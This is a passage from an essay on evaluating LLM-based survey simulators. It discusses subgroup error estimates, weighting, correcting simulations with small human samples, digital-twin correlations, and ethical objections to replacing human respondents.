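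$$\tilde{E}_k = \bar{E} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(E_k - \bar{E})$$

Suppose the average error is 6 and $\tau^2$ is 4.

| Group | Measured error | Standard error | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Small group | 12 | 4 | 7.2 |

The small group has the largest measured error, but there is better evidence that the simulator performs badly on the large group. The adjustment could be wrong, because the small group's true error may be 12. The benchmark should therefore publish both figures with an interval and describe the small group's result as uncertain, not acceptable.

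An average over several of the worst groups is also more stable than the figure for the worst group alone. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) tested this on image classifiers with up to 144 groups. With many groups, the worst group's accuracy sometimes came close to zero even when overall accuracy was fairly high. When there were at least 16 groups, choosing a model's settings by average accuracy on the three worst groups gave better final results for the worst group than choosing them by the worst group's accuracy alone. Averaging doesn't fully remove the bias, because the three groups also score worst partly by chance. To remove it, the organisers could identify the worst groups using half of the respondents and report those groups' errors on the other half.

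### Equal weights or population weights

An average weighted by population shows the error for a typical resident, while equal weights give a small group as much influence as a large one, which suits a benchmark about subgroups. But with equal weights, the result depends on how finely the organisers divide people. If they record 12 religions and two genders, religion counts six times as much as gender. Averaging within each attribute first, and then across attributes, gives religion and gender the same weight.

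It is less clear whether an equal-weight average can replace the worst-group figure. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that models with a higher equal-weight average tended to have higher accuracy for the worst group and smaller gaps between groups. But *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that improving the worst group's accuracy can make other important measures worse. Neither result comes from simulated surveys. A benchmark should report both averages and the corrected worst-group results, since a developer who sees only one figure may improve it while making the others worse.

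### Who decides which groups count

Statistics can show which groups a survey can measure, but not which ones matter. Barocas and colleagues note that many evaluations focus on groups that are already disadvantaged, because errors can add to existing injustices. They also warn that people may not want their group evaluated, since a dataset of who belongs to it can cause harm. Simmons and Savinov point out that accurately simulating respondents could help someone design a misinformation campaign as well as improve political representation. A benchmark that rewards accuracy for a small religious minority would also help people who want to manipulate that minority.

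Leaving a group out also has a drawback, because companies can simulate it anyway and nobody will know how wrong the results are. Before the survey, the organisers could invite organisations that represent small groups to nominate groups and questions, and to object to their own group being included. No organisation speaks for everyone in a group, so each participant should also be able to refuse to state an attribute or to let their answers be used for simulation. If so many people refuse that the remaining sample may no longer represent the group, the organisers should not publish a score for it.

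## What would a good score allow a user to conclude?

From a good score on held-out questions, a user can conclude roughly how wrong a simulator tends to be on questions like those in the benchmark. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. A town council can tolerate large errors if it is picking the most promising of five leaflets to test on residents, but not if it wants to publish what young renters think. Some researchers think good scores would justify using simulations for pilot studies and forecasts. Others would still want a small human sample for every new survey, and some object to replacing respondents no matter how accurate the simulation becomes.

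### Pilot studies and forecasts of experiments

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulation can already be used for pilot studies, which look for problems before the main study, and for exploratory work such as developing hypotheses. An error at that stage does little harm, because the final result still depends on human data. For more ambitious uses, they want researchers to repeat evaluations as models improve and identify where simulation works. They also encourage researchers to register a simulator's predictions, together with those of human experts, before anyone collects the data.

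The best evidence for this position comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments, which had involved 119,330 people and measured 469 effects. In a typical experiment of this kind, groups read different texts and answer the same questions, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable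 to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The effect of a treatment may be easier to predict than an opinion, because an error that is the same with and without the treatment cancels out. If a simulation overestimates support for a new library by 15 points both with and without a leaflet, it still gets the leaflet's effect right.

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. This matters little to someone choosing the most promising message, but a researcher who plans a study expecting an effect twice its real size would recruit only a quarter of the people required. Anthis and colleagues include estimating effect sizes among the purposes of a pilot, so a benchmark would have to show that the overestimate is consistent enough to correct.

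The evidence on groups is weaker. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects well across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Simulations of opinion tend to be less accurate for Republicans, so a score on opinions is a poor guide to how well a simulator predicts effects in the same group. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is substantially lower for groups than for whole populations. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a leaflet persuades renters more than homeowners.

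Anthis and colleagues also note that the earlier version of the experiment study did not separate the effects that people find hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. GPT-4 does seem to add information to human forecasts, since Bickley reports that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A benchmark measures errors on other questions. A researcher who asks even a few people the new question can measure the error on that question directly, then use it to correct the simulation. Statisticians call this rectification or prediction-powered inference. In an invented example, the council would proceed as follows:

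1. It simulates 10,000 residents, and 60 percent of them support the library.
2. It interviews 100 other residents, chosen at random, and 50 percent support the library.
3. It simulates the same 100 residents, and 64 percent support the library. The simulation is therefore 14 points too high for them.
4. It subtracts the 14 points from the simulated 60 percent, which gives a corrected estimate of 46 percent.

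The general formula also includes a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the simulation counts. If $\bar{y}$ is the average answer of the people interviewed, $s_n$ the simulated average for those same people and $s_N$ the simulated average for everyone else, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(s_N - s_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 64) = 46 percent, as above. With $\lambda = 0.3$ it is 48.8 percent, and with $\lambda = 0$ the council ignores the simulation and reports 50 percent. Researchers usually choose the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise.

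The simulation suggests that the 100 people interviewed happen to like the library slightly more than other residents do, so the formula lowers the estimate a little. If every simulated figure were 20 points higher, the result would be the same. A simulator's overall bias, which can give it a poor benchmark score, therefore has no effect on the corrected estimate. The correction helps only if the simulator predicts which people are more likely to say yes.

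*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three US survey questions, about what people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Each correction used 100 human answers. The table averages over the three questions and gives the error as a percentage of the true average answer.

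| How the models simulated answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in precision over the 100 people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier survey waves | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Demographic persona | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The large fall in error is mostly due to the 100 people. A random sample has no systematic bias, and the average $\lambda$ was only 0.05 to 0.3, so the method gave the simulation little weight. The last column shows what the simulation added. A gain of 6.9 percent makes 100 interviews as informative as 107. The largest gain on any question was 14.2 percent, for diet. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

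Ordinary survey adjustment could sometimes have improved precision more than the simulations did. Respondents' party had a correlation of 0.51 with their answers about the Supreme Court, so by the standard formula, adjusting the sample for party alone could have raised its precision by up to about 28 percent. The simulations, whose prompts included party, raised it by 1.0 to 2.6 percent. On diet, however, the persona based on earlier answers improved precision much more than adjusting for gender, the strongest single attribute, could have.

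### How many people does each small group need?

Krsteski and colleagues state that answers from 100 people can bring both population and subgroup estimates to within 5 percent, but their subgroup results only partly support this. They applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey and reported results for seven groups. The error fell for six groups, but only four ended below 5 percent. It rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women, and ended at 8.7 percent for men and 5.5 percent for people in households with incomes of at least $100,000. The 100 people came from the whole sample, so the smallest group would have included only about ten of them. None of the groups combined two attributes.

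Applying the same correction to every group works only if the simulation's errors are similar in size and direction across groups. In the earlier example, the town's group errors almost cancelled out, so correcting the total would change almost nothing and leave the estimate for the smallest group 10 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues warn that sparse human data can even increase a small group's error by pulling its estimate toward the majority's pattern.

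To correct a group separately, the researcher has to interview members of that group, and needs almost as many as an ordinary survey would. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulated and real answers of individual members, the simulation can at best reduce the required number of interviews from $n$ to

$$n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

This assumes that the researcher already knows the correlation and can simulate a very large number of other members. The table applies the formula to three correlations from earlier experiments, with a target of 400 interviews, a number that gives a margin of error of about 5 points on a yes–no question.

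| Experiment | Correlation | Interviews still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in 19 new studies | 0.20 | 384 |
| Best method for judgements of COVID-19 claims | 0.37 | 345 |
| Best twins of German panel members | 0.59 | 261 |

The correlations are for whole samples and could be lower within a small group, because its members share the attributes that much of the prediction depends on. Halving the number of interviews would require a correlation of about 0.71.

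### Why accurate predictions may save no interviews

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins have the necessary correlation, using the twins from Twin-2K-500 and 12 experiments that each compared two conditions. In such an experiment, a twin saves interviews only if it predicts who will answer above or below the average for their own condition, so the researchers measured the correlation within conditions. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

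| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the wording of a choice influenced the twins about as much as it influenced people, which would count as a success on a benchmark of effects. But among people who saw the same wording, the twins gave almost no information about who would answer higher or lower, so they could not replace an interview with any one person. The twins had the highest correlation in the proportion dominance experiment, where they got the direction of the effect wrong. The median correlation was 0.028.

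Wang, Hunt and colleagues then asked whether twins could make up the precision lost if a study recruited only 90 percent of its planned participants. This requires a correlation of about 0.32. At the experiments' real sample sizes, the twins failed in all 500 repetitions for each of the 12 experiments.

Many of these experiments measure quirks of judgement that a person's background may not predict. The researchers therefore added a more favourable test, based on a survey in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party viewed them. Party is directly relevant to those estimates. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation with individuals' answers, at 0.22, but its estimates of the gaps between perceived and actual hostility were off by 23.3 points. Qwen3.8-27B was off by only 15.8 points but had a correlation of 0.19. A researcher who wanted to save interviews would therefore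 choose the wrong model by relying on a benchmark that ranked models by overall error. Even under favourable assumptions, the best model reduced the variance of the estimates by only 6.9 percent.

These results concern one set of twins, two-condition experiments and one political topic. They don't rule out larger savings on questions about household circumstances, where the German twins did much better. The researchers still see a use for twins in developing hypotheses, screening treatments and designing questionnaires. They endorse the recommendation in *This Human Study Did Not Involve Human Subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) to simulate first and then validate the result with people.

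The case for a human sample has a practical limit too. It offers nothing to a user who can't reach the group at all.

### The objection to replacing respondents

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who is responsible for the center's methods, accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately. She still objects to replacing respondents, because she considers asking real people to be the point of polling. Polls give the public a voice, and leaders can learn from them what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. Smith and colleagues later found that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, but Kennedy's objection would stand even if the twins were accurate. A council with a perfect simulation of young renters might learn what they would have said without giving any of them a voice. A real renter can also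 reject the question or raise a problem the council had not considered.

Other researchers object on ethical grounds. A 2024 review by William Agnew and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues quote, concluded that proposals to simulate participants "ultimately conflict with foundational values of work with human participants". Krsteski and colleagues, who developed their method to make simulations usable, also argue that people should keep meaningful control over their answers. They add that some people rely on income from paid surveys, and that safeguards should keep power from concentrating in technology companies.

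Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that models that replace participants can harmfully misportray identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. A benchmark could address the part of this objection that concerns accuracy, but it would have to score the variety of answers within each group as well as the average. A better model might avoid misportraying a group, but using it would still not give the group's members a say.

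One reply is that ordinary polls also estimate the opinions of people who never answered. Few people respond to pollsters, and weighting makes each respondent represent many others. Multilevel regression also estimates a small group's opinion partly from other groups' answers. A Black Republican whom Pew did not interview contributes no more directly to its results than to a simulation's. But Pew's estimate still uses real people's answers to the question, and its random sampling gave nearly every adult a chance to be included. This defence of polling is weaker for groups with few respondents, because their published estimates may depend more on a statistical model than on their own answers.

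### What a benchmark could settle

Kennedy's objection is compatible with using models in pilot studies, because nobody loses the chance to be heard when a researcher tries out a questionnaire on a model before giving it to people. It does conflict with the later uses that Anthis and colleagues foresee, in which simulations would replace human participants in full studies that are too expensive or impossible to run with people.

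Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecaster can predict an election without interviewing anyone, and the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. There is no such count for opinion about a library, so if a simulation replaces the survey and is wrong, the council may never find out.

A benchmark could help a user decide how far to trust a simulation without new interviews. Suppose it contained 100 held-out questions, and the simulator's error for young renters was below 12 points on 90 of them. If the library question is similar to those 100, the council can expect about a 90 percent chance that the error is below 12 points. Simulated support of 75 percent would then be good evidence that most young renters want the library, while 55 percent would be a reason to interview them. An average error would not allow this reasoning, because it doesn't show how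 often large errors occur. The reasoning also fails if the council is simulating the question because it is unusual. The score applies only to the model version the organisers tested, and Bickley notes that the provider may change or retire that version without notice.

A benchmark could also show whether a small human sample would be enough to correct the simulation. It would have to include the direction of each group's error, which shows whether the same correction would work for every group. It would also need the correlation between simulated answers and individual people's answers, which shows how many interviews the simulation could save. A benchmark built from published group percentages, such as SimBench, can't provide this correlation because it contains no individual answers.

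A user cannot conclude from any score whether people are entitled to be asked for their views. A council that believes people have this right could still use an accurate simulator to draft its questionnaire or identify the groups it most needs to interview.
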